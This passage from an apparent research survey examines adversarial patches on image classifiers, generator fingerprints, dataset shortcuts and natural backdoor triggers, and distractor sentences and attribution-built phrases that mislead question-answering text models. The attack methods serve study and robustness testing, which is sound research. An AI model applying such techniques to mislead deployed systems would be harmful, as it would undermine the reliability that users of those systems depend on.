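| Hidden motif or fingerprint | Have a second generator draw the same thing; try the patch on other architectures | The effect shrinks or disappears |
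| Pasting | Paste in unrelated images of equal size; blur the edges | Unrelated images work nearly as well, or soft edges remove the effect |
| Resemblance to the target | Ask people who don't know the target what they see | They name the target |

Transfer to other architectures is the least decisive of these tests. A patch that fools only one network probably relies on something peculiar to it, but that can still be a learned association, like the igloo that made one scene classifier predict "clean room". Some evidence suggests that transfer does favour recognisable features over fine motifs. *NatADiff* reports an experiment in which the search altered each picture at random before the attacked classifier processed it. The resulting pictures fooled other architectures significantly more often than pictures made without the alterations, while fooling the attacked classifier about equally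 often. The proposed explanation is that the alterations weaken the part of the gradient that exploits local quirks, so the diffusion model adds meaningful features instead.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher pastes images onto many photographs of bees and measures a classifier's average confidence in "fly". The pasted images are all the same size and go in the same places.

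| What the researcher pastes in | Confidence in "fly" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% |
| An unrelated photograph | 5% |
| A photograph of coloured balls | 35% |
| The synthetic patch | 80% |

Pasting accounts for 3 points. The named feature, coloured balls, explains another 30, and 45 remain unexplained.

Those 45 points need not be an artefact. Part of them could come from the search adjusting the number, colours and arrangement of the circles, and the rest from a hidden motif, a fingerprint or some fly-like detail. A picture of coloured balls made by the same generator without optimisation would help separate these explanations. If it also reached about 35%, the fingerprint alone would have very little effect, and the remainder would have to come from something the search had added.

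The split also depends on the scale. Confidence changes slowly near 0% and 100% and quickly in between, while the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, follow the classifier's scores more closely. In log-odds, pasting adds 0.9, the coloured balls add 2.3 and the remainder adds 2.0, so the balls now have the largest effect of the three. Saying that the balls "explain 30 of 78 points" is therefore less exact than it sounds, although a large part of the patch's effect is still unexplained on either scale.

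### The crane and the pufferfish

Resemblance is hard to test because a picture can look different at different sizes. For example, the patch that Casper and colleagues aimed at "pufferfish" looks like a crane but has some of a pufferfish's colouring and pattern.

Shrinking an image from 224 pixels across to 56, the size of a pasted patch, reduces a leg 6 pixels wide to 1.5 pixels, which is barely a line, while a patterned area 100 pixels wide is still 25 pixels wide. So the crane could fade while the pufferfish pattern stays visible. Checking that the classifier does not assign the enlarged patch to the target class would not catch this. The patch would need to be tested at its pasted size, on both the classifier and people.

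People who judge what a patch looks like should not know its target, because knowing it makes traces of it easier to see. Casper and colleagues concede that the more a patch resembles its target, the less it is disguised and, arguably, the less adversarial it is. In most of their patches, however, they found the disguise much more prominent than the target.

Ordinary resemblance to the target class can't fully explain a strong patch, because small photographs of that class had almost no effect in the same paper's experiments. If the patch works by resembling a pufferfish, its pattern must trigger the pufferfish class more strongly than photographs of real pufferfish do. The classifier would then be relying on a few colours and textures where a person would want to see a fish. That is also a weakness, but a different one from associating cranes with pufferfish.

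### Generator fingerprints

Generators leave traces beyond the fine patterns that blurring removes. Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, trained networks to tell ImageNet photographs from generated pictures of the same 1,000 classes. They altered both kinds in the same way, for example by shrinking them, and trained a new network for each alteration and each generator. The table gives the accuracy on new pictures that originally measured 256 by 256 pixels, where guessing would give 50%.

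| Generator | Shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels | Cropped to 16 × 16 pixels | Very strong blur | Very strong JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 69.1% | 93.2% | 70.3% | 84.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 80.9% | 76.1% | 82.4% | 75.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 80.2% | 75.6% | 81.2% | 91.1% |
| Wukong | 81.1% | 97.5% | 83.9% | 92.6% |

A crop of 16 by 16 pixels is far smaller than a typical adversarial patch, so a patch is easily large enough to contain a fingerprint. The blurs and distortions used in a patch search probably don't remove it.

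Some of the accuracy must have a simpler source, because the networks were still right 59% to 69% of the time when Rafi and colleagues reduced each picture to a single pixel. One average colour can't hold much of a fingerprint, so the two collections probably also differ in brightness or in the scenes they show. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes a comparison that controls for content, in which a vision-language model captioned 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, and image generators recreated the pictures from the captions. A network could still separate the real pictures from the recreated ones with very high confidence, though not perfectly.

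*Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024) reports that most classifiers detected generated pictures with over 98% accuracy, after training on far fewer pictures than the diffusion models needed. Detection is much harder when one program has to handle many generators and kinds of processing. *REALIS* (2026) is a collection of 1.43 million images, including pictures from 42 generators. The best detector scored an AUC of only 0.752 on processed images from a difficult part of the collection. These results suggest that many traces are specific to the generator and to how the picture is processed afterwards. A second generator is therefore a useful test, since it is unlikely to leave exactly the same traces.

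Training a network to detect generators' fingerprints shows only that the fingerprints exist. An ImageNet classifier learned its classes from photographs, and nothing in its training linked a generator's traces to "fly". Ordinary classifiers do well on generated pictures. *GenSyn10* (2026) contains 60,000 small generated pictures in the ten classes of the standard photograph dataset CIFAR-10, and classifiers trained only on the real photographs labelled up to 96.86% of them correctly. For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated objects with many backgrounds, textures and materials. A CLIP model recognised 94% to 96% of them, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs, probably because generators tend to draw typical, clearly visible objects.

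A fingerprint alone is therefore a poor explanation for consistent errors towards one wrong class. It could still be part of an optimised patch, because the search strengthens any pattern the generator can produce that raises the target class's score.

### Stop signs that people do not recognise

Generators may also add subtle features of whatever they are asked to draw. Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, tried the kind of stop-sign attack described in *AngleRoCL* with three diffusion models, using requests such as a blue stop sign, a square one and one reading "hello". They ran five object detectors on the pictures. When the request changed the shape, colour, text and pattern together, the detectors still reported a stop sign in 6% of the pictures from DALL-E 2, 28% from Stable Diffusion 2 and 32% from DeepFloyd IF.

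The paper's most prominent result is weaker evidence of hidden features. When only the text was different, the detectors reported a stop sign in 88% of DeepFloyd's pictures, while only 7% of human answers did. But a red octagon that reads "hello" has a stop sign's shape and colour, which are enough to explain the detectors' answer. The human figures are also low overall, as the 82 participants recognised a stop sign in real photographs only 65% of the time.

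The pictures with all four changes are more informative, but they lack a control. COCO, the photo dataset used to train the detectors, has no class for any other road sign, so a detector might also report a stop sign in some photographs of ordinary blue or square signs. The results also varied greatly between detectors, from 0% to 60% for DeepFloyd's pictures.

Sato and colleagues tested the role of hidden features more directly with two ResNet-50 classifiers. They trained one on ordinary photographs of objects and the other on versions of those photographs processed to remove non-robust features, meaning patterns that help predict a class but make no sense to people. The table shows how often each network answered "stop sign".

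| Generator | Ordinary network, normal request | Ordinary network, all four changed | Second network, normal request | Second network, all four changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 100% | 70% | 100% | 34% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 80% | 66% | 78% | 58% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 100% | 98% | 100% | 92% |

The second network lost more accuracy when the four features changed, so the hidden patterns probably matter. But the gap is large only for DALL-E 2. For the other two generators, the second network still labelled most of the pictures "stop sign", which suggests the pictures kept some visible trace of a stop sign, or that the network had few better labels available. Sato and colleagues say their study can't settle the cause.

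They also tried the previous generation of image generators, using a program that steers BigGAN with CLIP. Its pictures produced far fewer detections, but this does not show that BigGAN is free of the problem. People almost never recognised a stop sign in its pictures, even when the request was for a normal one, so the pictures may just have been too poor to set off a detector.

### Checking generated failures on real photographs

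The best way to rule out a generator's artefacts is to reproduce the mistake without a generator. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) does this for failures found with the image generator Imagen. The paper's program generates many pictures of a class, collects those that a ResNet-50 mislabels, and has a captioning model describe them. It then generates new pictures from the descriptions to see whether the mistake becomes more common.

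One of the descriptions was "it is on a flower", for flies that the network labelled "bee". Another was "it is in a net", for crayfish that it labelled "chainlink fence". Wiles and colleagues repeated the test with 30 DALL-E 2 pictures per description, and then with 30 photographs per query from Google's image search.

| Source of the pictures | Fly → bee: plain | Fly → bee: on a flower | Crayfish → fence: plain | Crayfish → fence: in a net |
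|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 0.0014% | 0.72% | 0.00047% | 1.73% |
| DALL-E 2 | 0 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Google photographs | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

The effect has the same direction every time, but there are few real photographs. If the flower made no difference, two mistakes among 60 photographs would both fall in the flower group about one time in four. For the four crayfish mistakes, the chance is about one in 18. The nine mistakes with DALL-E 2 would all fall in the expected group only about once in 1,000 times, so the images from the second generator are stronger evidence than the photographs. The crayfish result is convincing mainly because it makes sense. The picture contains a net, and a network that must give one label may well choose the net.

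The case of the flies is less clear. Many of the flies that visit flowers are hoverflies, some of which look very much like bees, so when the classifier labels a fly on a flower as a bee, the resemblance may contribute as well as the shortcut. Image generators also make mistakes. Wiles and colleagues estimate that theirs drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time even when the request was unambiguous, which is twice the 0.72% of flies on flowers that were classified as bees. Some of the images classified as bees could therefore have shown bees, and a person would have to look at them to tell.

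Experiments with generated scenes complement copy-paste attacks. A generated scene may carry the generator's fingerprint, but it has no pasted border and shows the object at a natural scale. A pasted photograph has a border but no fingerprint, so a mistake that occurs with both kinds of image is unlikely to be caused by the border or the fingerprint.

Wiles and colleagues also tested transfer on 12,332 generated pictures that had fooled one ResNet-50. A second ResNet-50, trained the same way from a different random start, failed on 78% of them. Larger networks first trained on more photographs failed on 39% to 53%. Most of the failures are thus not specific to one training run, but about half disappear with a different design and more data.

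A classifier's mistake on generated pictures can also be real but wrongly explained. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain et al., 2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass", and a ResNet-50 recognised only 2% of the plates. The lack of food may explain this failure better than the grass does, because ImageNet's plates usually have food on them and the generated plates were almost all empty, even when the prompt did not mention grass.

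To separate the two explanations, Vendrow and colleagues used ImageNet's training photographs of plates to teach the generator a new word for that class. On images generated with this word, the classifier's accuracy was 90% for ordinary plates, 75% for plates in the grass and 6% for empty plates. To confirm that the missing food was the cause, they photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass. The classifier did have a shortcut, since it relied on food to recognise plates, but the experimenters had first blamed the grass, which they had asked the generator to draw. Blurring edges would not have corrected this mistake, and a second generator might not have either, because it might well draw empty plates too.

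Zhang and colleagues worked on a larger scale. They kept the generated pictures that four known models all got wrong, then had 679 people check that the object was really there, which left 4,835 pictures. Models that were not used in the selection also did badly on them. For comparison, they selected the ImageNet photographs that the same four models got wrong.

| Model not used in the selection | All ImageNet photographs | Hard generated pictures | Hard ImageNet photographs |
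|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 68.0% | 21.9% | 11.1% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 49.7% | 41.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

Failures on real photographs carried over to new models even more than failures on generated images, so models can share failures without a generator's artefacts. Some of the difference may come from ImageNet's wrong labels, because every good model will be marked wrong on a mislabelled photograph. The comparison also concerns the collection as a whole, so it doesn't show that a particular mistake, such as CLIP labelling a bench in a swimming pool "swimming trunks", would occur with a photograph.

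Another result suggests that part of the difficulty is specific to generated pictures. When Zhang and colleagues gave a ResNet-18 extra training on generated pictures that were easy for the four models, its accuracy on the hard generated pictures rose from 8.6% to 27.9%. On ObjectNet, a set of real photographs of objects in unusual settings, it rose only from 21.5% to 26.1%. The extra training pictures had the same kinds of background and material as the hard ones, which could explain some of the difference between the two gains.

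### What a natural replacement leaves open

A natural photograph can't contain BigGAN's fingerprint, so a successful copy-paste attack shows that the fingerprint isn't needed to cause the mistake. A hidden motif could still be the cause, because real objects also have textures and colours that people overlook. This matters most for SNAFUE, the automated search Casper and colleagues use to select natural images whose activations in the attacked network are similar to those of the synthetic patches.

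Suppose that two features describe every image: how strongly the network responds to coloured circles, and how strongly it responds to a fine banded texture. A synthetic patch has the values 1 and 5. People notice the circles and miss the bands, so they describe the patch as "coloured balls". A photograph of billiard balls has the values 4 and 0, and its cosine with the patch is

$$\frac{1\cdot 4+5\cdot 0}{\sqrt{26}\cdot\sqrt{16}}\approx 0.20$$

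A photograph of a striped beach ball, with the values 1 and 4, has a cosine similarity of 0.999, so SNAFUE would choose it. The photograph would probably fool the classifier, and a person who saw this would take it as proof that balls matter, although the bands caused nearly all of the effect.

The network's measure of similarity therefore helps find images that work, but it can't confirm that a person has correctly named the feature those images share. SNAFUE's control, which used pieces of target-class photographs, can't confirm this either, because it measures how strong the natural patches are, not which of their features matters.

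Two further sets of images would show whether the named feature or the patch's motif causes the mistake. The first would contain the named feature but have activations unlike the patch's, as the billiard balls do. The second would have similar activations but lack the named feature, such as images of a striped shirt. If the description is right, the first set should cause the mistake and the second should not. People who have seen neither the patches nor the classifier's answers should choose the first set using only the description.

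Another option is to select the natural images with a different network. If photographs that are close to the patch in a second network's activations fool the first network as often as those chosen with its own activations, the shared feature is not specific to the first network. It could still be a feature that people don't notice and that both networks learned from the same training photographs.

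## Could people have guessed these associations from the training data?

A copy-paste attack takes tens of thousands of runs of the classifier, and then more tests to rule out artefacts. If the association behind it is visible in the training photographs, someone could have found it with less work by looking through them.

Casper and colleagues attribute some of their classifier's mistakes to biases in the dataset. For example, cats make it mistake envelopes for cartons. They attribute other mistakes to the representations the network has learned. For example, black and white birds push its answer towards "killer whale". Whether people could have guessed a mistake probably depends on which kind it is.

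Training can produce a flawed network in two ways. If many photographs labelled "carton" show a cat in a box, counting cats as evidence for "carton" lowers the training loss, so training reinforces the mistake. Confusing birds with whales doesn't lower the loss, so a network that does this hasn't reached the best solution, perhaps because the same detectors respond to both.

### Counting what appears together

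For mistakes like the one with the envelopes, the number that matters is how much more often cats appear with cartons than with envelopes. Imagine an ideal classifier that treats everything in a picture $x$ as separate evidence. If someone adds a feature $F$ to the picture, the odds of the target class $t$ against the source class $s$ become

$$\frac{P(t\mid x,F)}{P(s\mid x,F)}=\frac{P(F\mid t)}{P(F\mid s)}\times\frac{P(t\mid x)}{P(s\mid x)}$$

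Suppose that 5% of the carton photographs and 0.2% of the envelope photographs showed a cat. The first ratio on the right would be 25. If the classifier gave a photograph a 98% probability of being an envelope and 2% of being a carton, adding a cat would raise the carton probability to 34%. Even a perfect learner would make this mistake, so anyone with the counts could predict it.

The counts require a list of everything in each photograph. ImageNet has only one label per picture, so a separate program has to find the other objects. Open Images, another large collection, has labels for many objects in each picture. Many objects often appear with a particular class, but not all of them help identify it. Chain-link fences, for example, often appear in ImageNet's photographs of tigers, cougars and Arctic foxes. A fence may therefore be evidence for a zoo animal, but it does little to distinguish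 one from another.

Counting also produces false leads. Pairing 1,000 classes with 1,000 objects gives a million combinations to test. A test that wrongly flags 5% of unconnected combinations would flag about 50,000 of them.

Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels, using statistical controls to remove random correlations. The remaining patterns changed networks' predictions in a predictable way. Their effects were more targeted than those of generic corruptions and carried over to networks with different architectures. This is good evidence that searching a dataset can reveal some of the associations that networks learn. However, generic corruptions are a weak baseline because they do not target any class, and a comparison with optimised patches would be a harder test. People might also never notice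 or name a pattern that a program finds in the statistics, so the result is stronger evidence that a computer could have predicted these associations than that people could have.

### Colours and shapes

Counting objects would not have predicted the mistake with the birds and the killer whale, because the connection in the photographs is at the level of colours and patterns. Photographs of killer whales presumably contain few black and white birds, so the ratio for birds would be unremarkable. The ratio for black and white patches would be very high, because killer whales are black and white. The parallel lines that led to "spatula" and the red cars that led to "fiddler crab" are similar cases, since many spatulas have parallel slots and many fiddler crabs have a large reddish or orange claw.

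A person checking the training data for shortcuts would probably not flag a whale's colouring. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) distinguishes spurious features, such as fingers for "band aid", from core features, which are always part of the object. A whale's colouring is a core feature, but the network errs by treating the same colouring on a bird as evidence of a whale.

Whether an association counts as a bias in the data or a quirk of the network therefore depends partly on which features someone checks. Checking only objects is not enough. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), crowd workers described patterns that ImageNet classifiers had learned from their training data. The patterns they identified most often involved colour and shape.

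### Reviews that start from a network

People have reviewed ImageNet's shortcuts on a large scale, but in the main reviews they looked at features selected using a network. Singla and Feizi started from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each of 232 classes, they selected the five most important neurons in the network's penultimate layer. They measured a neuron's importance to a class by multiplying its average activation on pictures the network assigned to that class by the weight connecting it to the class. For each neuron, five crowd workers saw the five pictures that activated it most, with the important areas highlighted, and decided whether the highlighted thing was part of the main object, a separate object or the background.

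*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) extended this review to the other 768 classes. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) covered all 1,000 classes with a different method and a stricter standard.

| Review | Classes | Features reviewed | Judged spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi | 232 | 1,160 | 160 (13.8%) |
| *Spuriosity Rankings* | 768 | 3,840 | 468 (12.2%) |
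| Neuhaus and colleagues | 1,000 | 10,000 | 322 (3.2%) |

Singla and Feizi tested some of their features by adding noise to the parts of pictures where those features appear. For the class "drake", noise on any of the spurious features lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 by more than 40%, while noise on any core feature lowered it by less than 5%. This shows that the network uses the surroundings, but not whether the surroundings alone would make it classify a picture without a duck as "drake".

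Neuhaus and colleagues wanted features that do exactly that, which they call harmful. They also used an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each class, they multiplied every activation in the penultimate layer by its weight towards the class. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most from one training photograph to another. This splits the score of class $k$ into separate contributions:

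$$f_k(x)=\sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)+\text{constant}$$

Here $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the contribution of component $l$ for the image $x$. To see what a component represents, they started from a plain grey image and changed it within a small limit to raise that contribution. If the result showed only a bird feeder and the network confidently classified it as "hummingbird", the feeder alone was probably enough to produce that prediction.

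A reviewer saw the ten most promising components for each class, each with its synthetic image and five training photographs. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The reviewer marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked these and kept 322 of them, which came from 233 classes.

Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed the features with photographs from the web that showed the feature without the class. Four ImageNet models, including some without adversarial training, labelled the photographs as the class anyway. For example, some of the photographs showed bees on a feeder, and the models labelled these unedited pictures "hummingbird". The researchers used their components to find the photographs, so the test shows that the mistake happens with real pictures but not how often a typical feeder would cause it.

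### Easy to see once someone points

Many of the features that networks associate with a class are easy to find in its training photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues found that 15% of the hummingbird photographs show a whole bird feeder and another 15% show part of one. A person who looked at 20 random photographs from the class would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one whole feeder.

*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) describes a less obvious association. Its method changes a picture until a classifier gives a chosen answer, and the changes show what the classifier associates with that answer. For "granny smith", a kind of apple, the changes included text. The researchers checked the class's 1,300 training photographs and found watermarks on 90 of them, 53 of which came from the picture agency iStockphoto. A person looking at 20 random photographs from the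 class would have a 76% chance of seeing at least one watermark, but would usually see only one or two. Most people would ignore these as an accident of where the pictures came from. The same method added cages for "white shark", and human hands and faces for "tench", a fish that anglers like to hold up to the camera. Someone looking through the tench photographs could easily have guessed that the hands would matter.

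In all these cases, people first found a feature by examining a network and then confirmed it in the photographs. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) describes a study in which 14 machine-learning practitioners each spent an hour with a tool that showed them features from a network. They recognised several surprising associations. One participant noticed that a feature used for "seat belt" looked like a hair detector. Another, after seeing what the network responded to, wanted to check whether most tiger cats in the training data had a green background.

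Neuhaus and colleagues' method reduced the number of training photographs people had to review from about 1.2 million to at most 50 per class. But a small team could look through all of them, since one person spending one second on each would finish in about 330 hours. It is harder to predict which things in the photographs will cause a network to make mistakes.

### Evidence that the photographs are to blame

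Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a network can learn an association without any false labels. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs and kept the label "cat". Networks trained on these photographs were more likely to predict "cat" when a picture of something else included a hat. Casper and colleagues suspect something similar happened with cats and cartons, but in the hat experiment the researchers knew the cause.

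They also describe patterns that work as triggers although nobody planted them. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else makes ImageNet classifiers output "tennis ball". On CIFAR-10, a small dataset with ten classes, antlers make networks more likely to output "deer". These examples show that ordinary training data can give an attacker a trigger, but neither is very surprising, because a picture with a tennis ball in it does show a tennis ball, and antlers are part of a deer. Since the label fits the pasted object, these are not copy-paste attacks in the strict sense.

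Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can tell a planted trigger from an ordinary feature of the data without assumptions about one or the other. The same problem affects anyone who checks a dataset for natural shortcuts. A program can detect that hats and cats occur together, but a person has to decide that hats should not count as evidence for a cat.

Their way of measuring a feature's strength would also help to test where an association comes from. Let $g(k)$ be a network's average performance on pictures with a certain feature, when exactly $k$ pictures with that feature were in its training set. The feature's strength is the gain from one more such picture:

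$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

They trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10's training data to estimate this for a small red square that they had planted in 1% of the pictures. Nobody could do that for every suspected association in ImageNet, but a rough version would be feasible. A researcher could remove every photograph of a carton with a cat in it, retrain the network a few times, and see whether cats still make it mistake envelopes for cartons. If they do, the explanation in terms of dataset bias is wrong or incomplete. This test would be harder to run for the black and white birds, because it is not clear which photographs to remove.

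In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for natural backdoors, which are triggers that work on networks nobody has tampered with. They found 315 in 56 networks, with at least one in each. One trigger, covering 0.9% of the picture, made a network from the official PyTorch website give the same wrong answer for 93.8% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures.

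To find the cause, they optimised four triggers on three CIFAR-10 networks at once and tried them on five networks with other designs. Most worked more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten classes. One trigger, which altered the features of the whole picture, worked only about half the time on three of the networks. For the published version, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), Tao, Cheng and colleagues trained three networks, each on a random 80% of the training pictures, and made a trigger for each. The table shows how often these triggers worked.

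| Trigger made for | On network 0 | On network 1 | On network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 0 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.3% |
| Network 1 | 85.9% | 91.8% | 91.5% |
| Network 2 | 81.6% | 80.9% | 93.1% |

All three triggers consisted mostly of blue pixels, and they worked nearly as well on the other networks as on their own. Tao and colleagues conclude that dataset composition is the main cause of natural backdoors, and that architecture and training procedure matter less.

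The evidence only partly supports them. Two random 80% subsets share about four fifths of their photographs, so the three networks learned from largely the same images. The networks with other designs were all convolutional, which may also give them shared weaknesses. A more direct test would train networks on different photographs of the same ten classes. If the triggers didn't work on those networks, the original photographs would be the likely source.

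Two of their other results fit the idea that the triggers exploit features from ordinary photographs. A defence that detects pictures with planted triggers worked on only three of 20 ImageNet networks when the trigger was a natural patch that works on any picture. Tao and colleagues explain that a planted trigger stands out from the rest of the picture, while a natural one consists of features that the network normally uses. They also retrained a CIFAR-10 network on patches that fooled it. This cut the success rate of new patches from 95% to 27% but lowered the network's accuracy only from 93.1% to 91.0%, so the network could do without most of what the patches had exploited.

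Tao and colleagues suspect that the networks learn similar low-level features from the data. Even if the dataset is the source, a person would have been unlikely to predict the blue pixels. Someone could easily check this by comparing the amount of blue in each class's photographs, but only if they already knew to look for blue.

### Too many things to check

A reviewer who spent 45 seconds on each of ImageNet's 999,000 ordered pairs of classes would need about 12,500 hours, or six working years. An attack also needs something to paste, and a list of 1,000 objects brings the total to 999 million combinations. Reviewing those at one second each would take 32 years without a break. With SNAFUE's quarter of a million natural images, there are about 250 billion combinations.

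People would start with classes that look alike and with objects that often appear beside them. But good guesses about one pair may not help with the next. Casper and colleagues also found that cats make their network classify photocopiers as printers. Someone who had noticed cats in the photographs of cartons would have had no particular reason to think of printers. By the formula for the odds, even counting the cats in printer photographs wouldn't help without a count for photocopiers.

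Singla and Feizi point out that methods that need people to suggest possible failures will miss the ones nobody thinks of. The watermarks on the apples are a good example because they are easy to see but also easy to dismiss.

An explanation that comes to mind after an attack is weak evidence that anyone would have predicted the mistake. Once people know that pasting a cat into a picture of an envelope makes the model label it a carton, they remember that cats sit in boxes. But if the cat had made the model label a carton an envelope, they could probably have explained that just as easily, since cats also sit on letters.

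### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have asked people to predict a classifier's mistakes from its training data alone and then compared their predictions with the results of an attack. In the nearest comparisons, a language model makes the guesses. In the search for photographs that make vision-language models report absent objects, for example, pictures optimised against the model were a better guide than a language model's written guesses. But the language model had not seen the training data, and a person who had might do better.

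A direct test could work like this:

1. The researchers choose 100 pairs of classes at random, half of them similar and half unrelated, before anyone runs an attack.
2. One group of people sees the training photographs of both classes and any object counts they ask for, but never the classifier or its answers. For each pair, they have half an hour to write down the ten things most likely to cause the mistake.
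3. A second group sees only the images that an attack such as SNAFUE has returned for the pair. They also write down ten things. A third list contains random objects.
4. Assistants who don't know which list a description came from collect ten photographs for each, without using the classifier.
5. The researchers paste all the photographs at the same size and in the same places into new pictures of the source class.
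6. They apply one rule to every description. It succeeds if its photographs raise the odds of the target against the source by a fixed amount more than unrelated photographs do.

SNAFUE screens 300 images on the classifier, which would give it an unfair advantage over the people. A fair comparison would either drop this screening, as in the steps above, or let the people submit 300 photographs for the same screening.

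The size of the experiment is manageable. Suppose 20% of the descriptions from the attack succeeded and 10% of those from people who had seen only the data. If the descriptions were independent, about 200 from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Descriptions for the same pair are not independent, so more would be needed, but the design produces 1,000 per group, which would leave a reasonable margin.

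The successful descriptions would also provide a better test of the distinction between biased data and quirks of representation. For each one, the researchers could count how often the feature appears in the training photographs of the target class and of the source class. Casper and colleagues' account implies that people who had seen only the data should find many of the features that are much more common in the target class, such as the cats, and few of the others. If they missed the more common features too, the attack would be useful even for associations that are visible in the data.

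## How are natural phrases found that mislead a text model?

A text model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. Anyone with a copy of the model can compute the gradient with respect to these numbers, as an attacker does for the pixels of a picture. But an attacker can't change a word slightly, the way they can make a pixel slightly brighter. If they move the embedding of "film" a little in the best direction, the result doesn't belong to any word, so they can only replace "film" with a different word.

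Small changes also affect meaning more in text than in pictures. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) compare a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 with an almost identical one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881, which states a different fact. Image classifiers are oversensitive, because their answers change even when the meaning of the picture does not. Jia and Liang argue that text models have the opposite weakness, overstability, and often fail to distinguish sentences when a small change has altered the meaning.

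### Distractor sentences

Jia and Liang exploited this weakness by adding an irrelevant sentence to a paragraph and leaving the question as it was. This is natural distractor insertion, which researchers have since also tried on mathematics problems. They used SQuAD, a collection of about 108,000 questions on paragraphs from Wikipedia, in which the answer is always a piece of the paragraph. They made the sentences in four steps:

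1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. About 50 handwritten rules turn the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
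4. Crowd workers correct the grammar, and others remove any sentence that is still ungrammatical or conflicts with the right answer.

This gives up to five sentences per question. The simplest version of the attack adds one of them at random, without using the model. It lowered the average score of 16 models from 75 to 47, on a 0 to 100 scale of word overlap with the correct answer. People's score fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. When the researchers instead ran the model on every sentence and kept the most damaging one, the models' average fell to 36. In 96.6% of the mistakes they examined in their four main models, the model had taken its answer from the added sentence.

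Jia and Liang found this weakness without looking inside any of the models. They guessed that the models were matching keywords, and they were right about all 16.

They also tried a search that ignores grammar. It starts with ten random common words and replaces them one at a time with common words or words from the question, choosing those that make the model's answer worst. The resulting gibberish lowered the average score of four models from 75.7 to 6.7, but gibberish made for one model worked much less well on others. Word strings made for the strongest of the four reduced its score to 2.7, while two models of a different design still scored 49 and 51 on them. On the grammatical sentences chosen for that same model, all four scored between 33 and 38. This resembles the finding for images that recognisable features carry over to other networks better than fine patterns do. Comparing the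 two text attacks is a little unfair because the grammatical one chooses among only five sentences, which gives it little room to adapt to one model.

Retraining a model on paragraphs with such sentences raised its score under the attack from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang used different fake answers and put the sentence at the start of the paragraph, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

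### Phrases made from the words a model relies on

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) describe the closest counterpart to a copy-paste attack in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*. They measured which words in a question a model relies on, then built harmless phrases from those words and added them to other questions.

Their measure, integrated gradients, compares the question $x$ with an empty question $x'$. It moves from one to the other in small steps and adds up the gradient along the way. The attribution of the $i$-th input is

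$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the model's confidence in its answer. The attributions add up to the difference in confidence between the full question and the empty one. If the confidence rises from 10% to 90%, for example, the words share 80 points between them.

One of the models they studied, Neural Programmer, answers questions about tables by choosing a series of operations, such as "take the first row" or "find the maximum". Words with little content often decided which operations it chose. In the question "what ethnicity is at the top?", "at" triggered an operation, and the model answered wrongly without it. "Not" and "same" also triggered operations, so the researchers used such words to write phrases that should not affect the answer. As a control, they wrote phrases from words with low attribution.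 The table shows the model's accuracy, which was 33.5% with no phrase added.

| Phrase | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| in not a lot of words | 20.6% | 10.0% |
| if its all the same | 21.8% | 18.7% |
| in not many words | 15.6% | 11.2% |
| one way or another | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| please answer (control) | 32.3% | 30.7% |
| do you know (control) | 31.2% | 29.5% |

If a question counts as correct only when the model answers it correctly with every phrase, the four phrases reduced accuracy to 3.3% and the two control phrases to 27.1%. Four phrases have more chances to mislead the model than two, but just two of the four, "in not a lot of words" and "if its all the same", together reduced accuracy to 5.6%. The wording therefore accounts for most of the effect.

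The control mattered more for a model that answers questions about pictures. Three phrases built from its important words lowered its accuracy from 61.1% to 19%, but three control phrases, such as "tell me", lowered it to 46.9%. So about a third of the drop came from adding any phrase.

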